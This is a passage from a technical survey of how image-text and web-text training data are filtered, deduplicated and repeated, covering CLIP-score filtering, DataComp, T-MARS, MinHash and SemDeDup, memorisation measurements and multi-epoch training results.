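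A trained CLIP model can classify images without specific training for the task. It embeds the image and the name of each possible class, then picks the class whose embedding is closest to the image's. Researchers usually report the accuracy of this zero-shot classification on ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 classes.

### LAION and the CLIP score

The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine similarity between its image embedding u and its text embedding v:

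score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between an image embedding and a text embedding can range from −1 to 1, but even well-matched pairs score far below 1. The nonprofit LAION used a cut-off of 0.28 for English, which corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees between the two embeddings.

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the nonprofit LAION built its largest dataset. The group collected images with alt-text from Common Crawl and dropped captions under five characters and image files under five kilobytes. It then scored the pairs with one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models and removed English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This last step removed about 90 percent of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

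A CLIP model trained on the English part of LAION-5B reached 73.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet. OpenAI's model, with the same architecture and training compute, reached 75.5 percent with about a sixth as many distinct image-text pairs. OpenAI had not released its data, so outsiders could not tell whether the difference came from where it collected the pairs or how it selected them.

### DataComp

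*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that fixes the pool of image-text pairs, the model and the training recipe, so that only the choice of pairs varies. The largest pool has 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, and random subsets of it form pools of 1.28 billion, 128 million and 12.8 million. The researchers had already removed explicit or unsafe material and near-duplicates of test images from the "unfiltered" pool, and blurred faces. The text benchmark DataComp-LM later followed the same design.

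At each size, the model sees as many pairs during training, counting repeats, as the pool contains, so a model trained on a third of the pool sees each pair three times. The researchers test every model zero-shot on 38 classification and retrieval tasks, where retrieval means finding the right image for a caption or the reverse.

They compared these filters:

- Basic rules keep pairs with an English caption of more than two words and an image that is neither tiny nor very elongated.
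- The text-based filter keeps captions that contain the name of an ImageNet class.
- The image-based filter sorts images into 100,000 groups by embedding and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet's training photos.
- LAION's filter combines its language check with its CLIP-score cut-off.
- The CLIP-score filter keeps the 30 percent of pairs that score highest with a larger OpenAI model.
- The combined filter keeps pairs that pass both the image-based and the CLIP-score filter.

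| Filter | Share of pool kept | ImageNet, 128M pool (percent) | ImageNet, 12.8B pool (percent) | 38-task average, 12.8B pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.6 | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| Basic rules | 23% | 22.6 | – | – |
| Text-based | 24% | 25.5 | – | – |
| Image-based | 23% | 26.8 | – | – |
| LAION | 10% | 23.0 | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| CLIP score | 30% | 27.3 | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Combined | 11% | 29.7 | 79.2 | 66.3 |

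Training on any of the filtered datasets gave better results than training on the whole pool. Of the CLIP-score thresholds tested, the one that kept about 30 percent of the pairs worked best. Larger random subsets always did better than smaller ones, so the gain from filtering came from which pairs were kept rather than from having fewer of them.

At the largest scale, the combined filter kept 1.4 billion pairs, which became the DataComp-1B dataset. A model trained on this dataset beat OpenAI's model by 3.7 points on ImageNet with the same compute. It also slightly beat a larger model trained on LAION's English data with nine times the compute.

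The combined filter's good results on ImageNet are partly circular, because it selects images that resemble ImageNet. It beat the CLIP-score filter by 2.8 points on ImageNet but by 1.3 points on the 38-task average, where the two tied with the 128-million pool. On retrieval tasks with the largest pool, LAION's filter did best. With the smallest pool, the combined filter left only 1.4 million pairs and did worse than the CLIP score alone. All these comparisons hold compute equal, so they do not show what happens when training continues for much longer.

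### A better model is not always a better filter

Newer CLIP models soon surpassed OpenAI's on ImageNet, so Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, tested whether higher ImageNet accuracy also makes a CLIP model a better filter. They filtered the 128-million pool with many CLIP models and trained a new model on each selection. A CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the quality of its selection. One model with 30 percent lower ImageNet performance than OpenAI's was just as good a filter.

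The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. The researchers trained filters on 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a cleaned public dataset, and replaced a growing share of them with raw web pairs. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell gradually as this share grew, but even a small share of raw pairs left them only slightly better than no filter. A plausible reason is that a model trained on mismatched pairs learns to give some of them high scores, which makes it worse at detecting wrong captions even if it can still recognise the objects in an image.

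Fang and colleagues also tried filters that do not compare image and caption. Classifiers trained to distinguish ImageNet photos from ordinary web images, similar to the quality classifiers used for text, raised the accuracy of models trained on the filtered data from 17.6 percent to between 24.2 and 26.6 percent. When the classifiers used Conceptual 12M as the good examples instead, accuracy was 20.3 to 21.8 percent, compared with 28.9 percent when the filter was a CLIP model trained on Conceptual 12M.

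The best filter was a small CLIP model trained on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then tuned on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photos. It kept the top 15 percent of the 12.8-billion-pair pool. A model trained on this selection reached 81.4 percent on ImageNet, compared with 79.2 for DataComp-1B, but the 38-task average rose only from 66.3 to 66.9. In a separate comparison with a smaller model, tuning the filter on ImageNet and the captioned photos raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.9 to 76.2 percent, while the average barely changed, from 61.2 to 60.9. Much of the ImageNet gain therefore comes from tuning the filter toward that benchmark.

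The verified pairs were more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. Adding them to the selected web pairs in the final model's training data changed ImageNet accuracy from 81.4 to 81.3 percent. Few teams have 357 million verified captions, but a filter trained only on public datasets also did slightly better than OpenAI's model (59.1 against 57.8 percent on ImageNet with the 1.28-billion pool).

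### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

A high CLIP score can come from the wrong feature. A photo of a book cover often has the book's title as its caption, and a CLIP model can match the two by reading the letters. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, examined 500 pairs from LAION by hand:

| What in the image matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
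| The picture, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and its text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

A model therefore learned little from a fifth of the pairs except how to read text in images. Dropping every image whose text matches its caption would also remove useful pairs. For example, an image of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" with the caption "vintage wine" still shows what a wine bottle looks like.

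Their method, T-MARS, separates the two cases by hiding the text:

1. A detector finds the regions of the image that contain text, without reading it.
2. The program paints over each region with the average colour around it.
3. A CLIP model scores the painted-over image against the original caption.
4. The filter drops pairs with a low score. Training uses the original images of the remaining pairs.

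A book cover loses most of its score, while the wine bottle's score stays high enough to pass. Of the 500 pairs, the method removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched, but the separation is rough, since it also removed 50 of the 96 in which both matched. On DataComp's 128-million pool, filtering with this method gave an ImageNet accuracy of 33.0 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for the plain CLIP score.

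Maini and colleagues measured the harm directly by adding artificial pairs of each kind to a base of 180,000 good ones. Pairs whose captions matched only the text in the image lowered accuracy about as much as pairs with plainly wrong captions (−0.89 and −0.80 per million pairs added, on the study's scale). Pairs whose captions matched the picture raised it by 0.23 to 0.27, regardless of any text in the image. Removing a bad pair therefore improved accuracy about three times as much as adding a good one. But the tests measured object recognition, and training a model to read signs or documents may require the pairs that T-MARS discards.

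*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) describes a remedy that needs less compute, calculating the CLIP score on a mirror image of each picture, where text is harder to read. It reports that this worked better than the plain score when the filter kept 40 percent of the pool or less.

Raising the cut-off on the plain CLIP score does not solve the problem. LAION pairs have already passed one CLIP-score filter, and when Maini and colleagues kept only the higher-scoring half, accuracy was slightly lower than without further filtering. In *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, Go, Lee and Choi (2026) found a similar limit on a cleaned dataset of about 3 million pairs. They tested whether models can distinguish a correct caption from one with a small error. Scores rose from 57.7 with all pairs to 58.3 with the top 70 percent, then fell to 57.9 with the top half. These differences come from single runs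 and may be noise.

One filtering method replaces the nouns in a caption one at a time with a made-up word and measures how far the CLIP score drops. If "apple tree after winter pruning" scores almost as high with a nonsense word in place of "pruning", that word adds little to the match. The researchers first dropped the 30 percent of pairs with the lowest CLIP scores, then kept the pairs whose words contributed most to the match, leaving half the dataset. On a test of relations between objects, a model trained on this half scored 1.0 point higher than one trained on the top half by CLIP score.

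Companies now combine several such methods. *TuringViT* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xpeng, describes filtering out blurred or tiny images, generating captions, and scoring captions lower if they would fit many other images equally well. The resulting model outperformed a leading open model while using a tenth as much data, but the developers also changed the model's architecture, so the report does not isolate the effect of curation.

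### Why filtering can help, in theory

Pareek, Oh and Du (2025) proved in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that filtering can improve a model in a simplified version of CLIP training, even though the filter discards some good pairs along with the bad. In their setup, a fraction η of n pairs is clean, meaning that image and caption express the same r underlying features. In all other pairs, the caption belongs to an unrelated image. They measure error as the distance between the features that training recovers and the true ones.

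Mismatched pairs cancel out on average, so they weaken the signal to a fraction η of its full strength. The random error shrinks only with the square root of n. Without filtering, the error is therefore at most of the order

(1/η) × √(r d a / n)

where d is the larger of the image and text input sizes and a is a factor for noise. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on η and n cannot be better than this in general.

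The filtered version needs no outside model. It trains a teacher on half of the pairs, scores the other half with it, keeps the pairs above a threshold, and trains a new model on those. With the best threshold, the error is at most of the order

min{ √(r d b / (η n)), √(r³ d b / n) }

where b is another noise factor. Both bounds also have a small term of order 1/n. They hold with high probability and require n to be at least of the order d/η², with further noise factors.

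This example uses a million pairs and r = 4, and leaves out the constants, the noise factors and the common factor √(rd). If a quarter of the pairs are clean, the error is 1/(0.25 × 1,000) = 0.004 without filtering and 1/√(0.25 × 1,000,000) = 0.002 with it. Reaching 0.002 without filtering would take four million pairs. If only 1 percent are clean, the error is 0.1 without filtering and 4/1,000 = 0.004 with it, because the second expression in the minimum is then the smaller one.

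The second expression does not contain η, and it applies when η falls below about 1/r². Here filtering does better than picking out every clean pair, which would give 0.01, because some mismatched pairs match by chance. If a caption written for one apple tree is paired with a photo of another, the pair is technically corrupt but still useful, and it passes the filter.

The theorem does not specify where to set the threshold, and it assumes linear networks and captions that are wrong at random. Real captions are often wrong in systematic ways, as with the book covers, and a teacher trained on such pairs would score them highly. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues with increasingly raw data, accuracy fell more slowly with filtering than without, which Pareek and colleagues cite as evidence that the pattern carries over.

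### Filtering without an outside model

Most of these experiments do not count the data and compute used to train the filter. Radford and colleagues trained OpenAI's CLIP models for 32 passes through 400 million pairs, or 12.8 billion samples. That is a hundred times what a model sees in DataComp's 128-million test, so some of the gain from filtering with CLIP may come from what it learned in that larger training run. The filter can also pass on its weaknesses. OpenAI's model does poorly on subjects that appeared after its training, such as Covid-19, and may reject good pairs about them.

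In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) used the model being trained to select its own training data, and counted every sample it processed during selection and training. The model starts on the full pool. After each round of 12.8 million samples, it scores all pairs, and the top 30 or 40 percent get double weight in the next round. No pair is permanently dropped, because a model early in training cannot distinguish a difficult pair from a wrong one.

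They used the 11.5 million pairs of DataComp's smallest pool that were still online and trained for eight rounds:

| Training data | ImageNet (percent) | 38-task average |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| Top 30 percent by OpenAI's CLIP score | 7.3 | 17.3 |
| The same 30 percent mixed with all pairs | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Self-filtering, top 30 percent | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Self-filtering, top 40 percent | 9.4 | 19.5 |
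| New model trained on the final self-filtered mix | 9.9 | 19.7 |

On ImageNet, self-filtering clearly beat training on everything, and results varied by only about 0.1 points between random seeds. The average score varied by about 1 point between seeds, which is more than any gain in the average. The comparison leaves out the compute spent on scoring pairs and on the complete earlier run that produced the last row's data. The method has been tried only on pools of up to 128 million pairs.

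Training only on OpenAI's selection did worse than training on all pairs, although the same kind of selection did best in DataComp's shorter test on this pool. In this longer run, the model went through the selected pairs about 30 times, compared with nine times for the full pool. This is a first sign that the best filter depends on the length of training.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also found that, within one training run, later and better versions of a model were better filters. This is consistent with the result of Fang and colleagues if a filter's quality depends mostly on its training data, because versions from one run share nearly the same data, whereas CLIP models from different teams do not.

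### Choosing images without captions

Some vision models, such as Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, learn from images alone by comparing different crops of the same picture, so inaccurate captions don't affect their training. The main difficulty is balance, because a random sample of web images contains far too many pictures of a few common subjects.

*DINOv2* (2023) removed near-duplicates from a large pool of web images, then searched the pool for images similar to those in trusted collections such as ImageNet. For collections of over a million images, it took a fixed number of nearest neighbours for each image, usually four. For smaller ones, it divided the pool into 100,000 clusters and drew 10,000 images from each cluster that contained more than three images from the trusted collection, up to a million in total. The resulting set contained 142 million images.

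The developers compared this set with ImageNet-22k, a smaller labelled collection, and with 142 million uncurated web images. The uncurated set is the more informative comparison because it has the same number of images as this one. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of such models, concludes from the results that size and quality both mattered, but quality mattered more.

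Retrieval needs trusted collections that someone has already assembled, as *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) notes, and it favours the subjects they cover. A later method, hierarchical k-means, does not need these collections. Ordinary k-means groups similar images into clusters, but a very common subject, such as selfies, takes up many clusters, so drawing equally from each would still give too many selfies. The hierarchical version clusters the cluster centres, then repeats the process on the resulting centres, so that the selfie clusters merge into a few large groups. The program then draws about equally from the top groups and works down through the levels. *MarineSet* (2026) describes the same procedure with four levels for underwater sound recordings, so it is not specific to images.

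*DINOv3* (2025) used clustering to select 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts and mixed them with images found by retrieval. In shorter training runs, it compared the mix with the raw pool and with each method alone. Neither method was best on every test, and the mix did best overall. Clustering gives broad coverage, while retrieval supplies more of the subjects that common benchmarks test.

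## Experiments on removing duplicates

To find duplicates, a developer has to compare documents with one another, whereas a quality filter can score each document on its own. Comparing every pair would take too long, because a billion documents form about 5 × 10^17 pairs. Developers use four main methods to avoid most of these comparisons, which differ in what they count as a copy.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

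Exact hashing finds identical texts. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, called a hash, which is always the same for the same text. A deduplication program computes the hash of each document and drops any document whose hash matches an earlier one.

To save memory, many pipelines store the hashes in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Each document's hash points to a few positions in the row. If the bits at those positions are all 1 already, the program treats the document as a repeat. Otherwise it keeps the document and sets those bits to 1. A Bloom filter never misses a repeat, but it sometimes drops a new document because earlier ones had already set all its bits to 1.

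Exact hashing fails as soon as one character differs, such as the date in a page header. Lee and colleagues built a tool that instead finds repeated passages inside otherwise different documents (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*). It uses a suffix array, where a suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text:

1. Join all documents into one long sequence.
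2. Sort the suffixes alphabetically and store their starting positions. This list is the suffix array.
3. Compare each suffix with the next one in the list.
4. If the two begin with the same 50 or more tokens, cut that passage from one of the two places.

In alphabetical order, the suffixes of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", which start at positions 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2. Sorting brings repeats together, so one pass through the list finds them all. The array of starting positions takes 8 bytes per token, or 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens.

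### Near-duplicates

MinHash finds documents that are similar as a whole. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences, usually of five words, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two such sets A and B:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity s of two documents is the number of five-word sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either. The sentence "prune apple trees in late winter before buds open" has five such sequences. If another page ends it with "swell" instead of "open", the two versions share four of six sequences, so s = 0.67. Replacing "late" would change all five sequences and give s = 0. In a document of 1,000 words, changing one word leaves s at about 0.99.

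The method works as follows:

1. Apply a hash function to every five-word sequence in a document and keep only the smallest result.
2. Repeat this with many different hash functions.
3. Divide the results into b bands of r values each.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all r values match in at least one band.

A hash function in effect shuffles the sequences of both documents into a random order. The smallest values match if the first sequence in that order is one the documents share, which happens with probability s. All r values in a band therefore match with probability s^r, and the probability that at least one of b bands matches is

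1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The program only has to look up documents that share a band, so it never compares most pairs. This step is called locality-sensitive hashing.

*The FineWeb Datasets* gives the settings as 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. For s = 0.75, one band matches with probability 0.75^8 = 0.100, so the documents match with probability 1 − 0.900^14 = 0.77. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 values in 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cut-off but takes far more computation:

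| Jaccard similarity | Match with 14 bands of 8 | Match with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

FineWeb's pipeline then links matches into clusters and keeps one random document from each. If A matches C and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B do not match. Before clustering, Lee and colleagues checked each match by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other.

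The settings may matter as much as the choice among these three methods. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) compared four combinations with a 1-billion-parameter model in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*. Average benchmark scores ranged from 47.8 to 49.2, and the best and worst both came from versions of a Bloom filter.

### Semantic duplicates

Paraphrases and cropped images escape all of these methods. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, searched for them with embeddings:

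1. Use a pretrained model to compute an embedding of each image or document.
2. Divide the embeddings into clusters with k-means. The researchers used 50,000 clusters for 440 million images.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within a cluster, and treat a pair as duplicates if it is at least 1 − ε.
4. From each group of duplicates, keep the item farthest from the centre of the cluster.

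Clustering reduces the number of comparisons from about 1.9 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^12, but the method misses duplicates that fall into different clusters. The choice of which duplicate to keep had little effect on ImageNet accuracy, which was between 66.7 and 66.9 percent whether the method kept the farthest, the nearest or a random one.

The choice of ε matters more, because no clear line separates a copy from a similar item. A very small ε matches copies of the same photo with different margins, while a large one also matches photos of two golden retrievers in two parks. *CuraWeb* describes a weighted vote for text pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1.00, which keeps technical documents that a fixed cut-off would remove.

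*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) extends SemDeDup. The researchers noticed that some clusters in web text consisted almost entirely of template pages, such as Nike shoe adverts, that MinHash had missed. Their method first runs SemDeDup and keeps 75 percent of the documents. It then clusters the remaining documents again and discards those closest to each centre, which are the most typical. To keep a quarter of the original collection, the second step keeps a third of the documents left after the first. The second step goes beyond deduplication, since a typical document need not be a copy of another.

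### Copies and memorisation

Lee and colleagues applied MinHash and exact-substring matching separately to four English datasets. Hashing had already removed some copies from two of them. It was applied to paragraphs in C4 and to the first 100 characters of each article in RealNews, a news collection.

| Dataset | Near-duplicates among training examples | Training tokens in repeated 50-token passages | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in the training set |
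|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark (single news sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

Many near-duplicates in C4 were machine-generated pages, such as flight adverts that differed only in cities and dates. One 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

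To measure the effect on copying, the researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on each deduplicated version. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The researchers counted every token that belonged to a 50-token passage copied word for word from the training data:

| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | Copied tokens after two epochs |
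|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| C4 after MinHash | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 after exact-substring matching | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Removing duplicates reduced copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one epoch and 6 to 9 after two. Only the data differed between the models, so this is good evidence that duplicates cause memorisation. The count does not separate harmful copying, such as repeating a phone number, from harmless copying of stock phrases.

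Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, then measured how copying depends on the number of duplicates. They call a passage extractable with k tokens of context if a model that always picks the most likely next token produces the passage exactly when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data. They tested GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on The Pile, using passages that occur there between 2 and 900 times.

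Each doubling of the number of copies added about the same number of percentage points to the extractable share. Larger models and longer context had a similar effect. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages, and the largest model reproduced 33 percent with 50 tokens of context and 65 percent with 450. These shares are high because the sample, by design, contains many heavily duplicated passages.

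A good model might also guess some passages without having seen them. To check this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. Most of GPT-Neo's completions were therefore due to memorization.

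Deduplication reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Carlini and colleagues extracted some passages that had only a few copies in the data, and deduplication leaves in place a password that appears only once. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an open language model, still treats the reduced leakage as reason enough to deduplicate the data for any model in public use, even if loss and benchmark scores do not improve.

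### Effects on capability

The evidence on capability is weaker. Many of these studies report perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the validation loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Lee and colleagues found similar perplexity with and without deduplication on C4 validation texts without near-duplicates in the training set. On texts with near-duplicates there, the models trained on deduplicated data had higher perplexity, as one would expect if they could no longer rely on memory. On Wikipedia text, exact-substring matching lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points. This is probably a real gain, since smaller models varied by only about 1 point.

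Deduplication also shrank the datasets by up to 19 percent. The study therefore supports the claim that removing duplicates saves training compute without making a model worse at predicting new text. It did not test models on benchmarks, or on tasks such as answering factual questions from memory, where some repetition might help.

Duplicates shared between training and test data make a model's perplexity misleadingly low. The language model Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 21.8 on the official validation set of the One Billion Word Benchmark. Its perplexity was 10.1 on examples with a near-duplicate in its training data and 23.6 on the others.

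*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a contrary result. Its 146-million-parameter models had a higher test loss when trained on a further deduplicated version of C4 than when trained on the regular one. But this comparison has the same problem, because the test text came from regular C4, and models trained on that version may have scored better by memorising duplicates.

Semantic methods have brought clearer gains, though they also change which kinds of text the model sees. Tirumala and colleagues trained 6.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from web pages already deduplicated with MinHash. A model trained on data selected with D4, a semantic method, needed about 20 percent fewer training steps to reach the perplexity of a model trained on a random selection. At the end of training, its average accuracy on 16 tasks was 2 percent higher.

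In this comparison, D4 selected training data from a source collection four times the size of the training set. Strict selection improved predictions of books, encyclopedias and other non-web text but worsened predictions of web pages. When the source was no larger than the training budget, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained twice on the half D4 selected still had a lower non-web perplexity than one trained once on everything (16.10 against 16.27).

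Abbas and colleagues found that applying SemDeDup to C4, which contains fewer duplicates than most web data, saved 10 to 15 percent of the compute needed to reach a given perplexity. They tested only small language models.

### Within each crawl or across all of them

A developer who combines several crawls can remove duplicates within each crawl or across the whole collection (global deduplication). *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that removing them within each crawl produced better models, although Hugging Face's developers had expected global deduplication to do so.

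The experiment started with 96 crawls containing about 36 trillion tokens. Global deduplication went from the newest crawl to the oldest and removed any document that matched one already kept. This left 4 trillion tokens and removed as much as 90 percent of the oldest crawls. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens.

They then trained models of just under 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on globally deduplicated data scored little better than one trained on data with no deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb. The model trained on data deduplicated separately within each crawl matched the RefinedWeb model.

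To find out why, the developers examined a crawl from 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on those tokens and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. In samples the developers read, the kept text had more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

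A likely reason is that useful pages stay online and turn up in later crawls, while much of the junk disappears. Suppose the post on pruning apple trees appears in 50 crawls, and 50 different spam pages appear in one crawl each. Deduplicating each crawl separately leaves 50 copies of the post and 50 spam pages. Global deduplication leaves one copy of the post and the same 50 spam pages, so spam rises from half of the pages to nearly all of them.

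Always keeping the newest copy of a duplicated page skews a corpus toward recent pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fewer than 20 percent of pages collected around 2020 remained after this kind of deduplication.

FineWeb's developers suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100, roughly the number of crawls, can do harm. After deduplicating each crawl separately, they also tried four lighter kinds of global deduplication, based on web addresses or repeated lines, but all four made the models worse.

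Later work suggests that the harm comes from giving every surviving page the same weight. *FineWeb2* deduplicated each language globally, recorded how many copies each document originally had, and used these counts to decide how often to repeat it. This improved results even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little or not at all, so the number of copies seems to contain some information about quality.

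The original test was also too short to show the full harm of leaving duplicates in. The developers simulated an extreme case of 100 identical crawls of 200 billion tokens each. A sample of 350 billion tokens would then contain each document 1.75 times on average, while a training run on 15 trillion tokens would contain it 75 times. Experiments that repeat data on purpose measure the harm more directly.

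Other developers have reached different conclusions. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024) follows FineWeb in deduplicating each crawl separately, then removes duplicates between neighbouring crawls and repeated web addresses within each year. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) favours global deduplication because the same document may appear in more than one of a dataset's sources.

The copies left in FineWeb can make up a large part of a specialised selection. In *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) selected about 21 million documents on manufacturing from FineWeb and removed about 80 percent of them with MinHash and SemDeDup. A small model trained on the remainder needed a third less training time and scored slightly higher on average than one trained on the full selection (82.6 against 82.5 on one group of tasks). Because they applied both methods together, the result doesn't show how much of the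 effect came from removing copies across crawls.

### Duplicate images

Web images contain even more repetition. In a 440-million-pair subset of LAION, Abbas and colleagues found that half the images had a duplicate with a similarity of at least 0.97. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

They trained CLIP models for 32 epochs on the full subset and on deduplicated versions of it. Removing 37 percent of the pairs did not lower ImageNet accuracy, whereas removing pairs at random lowered it much more. When they removed half the pairs, training took half as many steps and accuracy fell slightly, but some extra training more than made up for it:

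| Pairs kept | Training steps, relative to the full run | ImageNet (percent) | Average of 24 tasks | Average of 6 harder image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 68.7 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 68.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| 50% | 75% | 69.2 | 55.1 | 56.4 |

Finding the duplicates took about 1 percent as much compute as the full training run. With 63 percent of the pairs, scores on individual tasks changed by between −6.4 and +15.3 points, a wide range that the averages don't show. The method also ignores captions, so it may discard a duplicate image whose caption contains new information.

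Other researchers have repeated the main result. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports cutting a different LAION subset from 377 million images to 199 million with negligible loss of performance. Developers have since used versions of the method on new data. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports removing about 30 percent of its training videos, and *IronViT* (2026) describes nearly the same steps for images.

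For image generators, the main concern is copying. OpenAI noticed that predecessors of its DALL-E 2 model sometimes reproduced training images. Its researchers generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data and inspected the closest matches by hand. They found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1 percent. Nearly all were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data. One, a drawing of a clock, appeared there many times with the hands in different positions.

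To remove duplicates, the researchers clustered the images and compared images within each cluster. In a test on part of the data, they found 85 percent of duplicate pairs using one clustering with 1,024 clusters. Because different clusterings separate different pairs, they combined five and found 97 percent. Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset.

They then trained two models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated version. When they repeated the search with the second model, they found no copies, even after comparing each generated image with the entire training set. A search with other prompts, or with many images per prompt, might still find some.

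Human raters slightly preferred the images from the model trained on deduplicated data. The researchers had worried that removing near-duplicates would make the model worse, since drawings of one clock at different times could help it learn to show the time.

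## Experiments that repeat data on purpose

Removing duplicates from web text also changes which kinds of pages remain, so deduplication studies cannot isolate the harm from an extra copy. Researchers can measure that harm more directly by repeating a known amount of text that is already clean.

The results of these experiments depend on how much of the text they repeat. With a budget of 100 billion training tokens, one experiment might train four times on a set of 25 billion. Another might train once on 90 billion tokens and spend the remaining 10 billion on 100 passes through a set of 100 million. The first repeats everything, as a developer who has run out of text would, while the second repeats a small part many times, as happens when a developer misses clusters of copies in a web crawl.

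### Repeating the whole training set

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs, mostly on text from C4. The main comparison fixed the model's size and the number of training tokens and varied only how many of those tokens were distinct. The text was reshuffled after each epoch.

An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion. The same study also tested 4.2-billion-parameter models on 19 language tasks, using five random seeds for most of them. Scores did not differ significantly up to about four epochs, then began to fall. In some runs with 44 epochs, loss started rising partway through training.

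To summarise the runs, the researchers assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the shrinking values gives the effective data D′, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + h × U × (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/h))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, k is the number of epochs, and h is a constant that the researchers estimated at 15.4. Each repeat is then worth about 6 percent less than the last. For 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

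| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 97% of a fresh one |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 91% |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,058 billion | 64% |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,517 billion | 36% |

D′ never exceeds 1,640 billion tokens, however long training continues. Repeating data for four epochs does little harm because loss depends only weakly on the amount of data. A 7 percent reduction in effective data raises the data term of the scaling law by about 2.5 percent, and that term is a small part of the total loss.

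The same approach discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the unique data. These extra parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens do, so the researchers recommend increasing the number of epochs slightly faster than the model size as compute grows. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and a fixed compute budget. A model with 27 percent fewer parameters, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than the one the Chinchilla rule recommended.

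### How the best number of epochs changes

Four epochs is not a fixed limit. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared runs that repeated data with single-epoch runs on either the same unique text or an equal total amount of fresh text. In the main experiments, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five epochs when training used 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it used 300.

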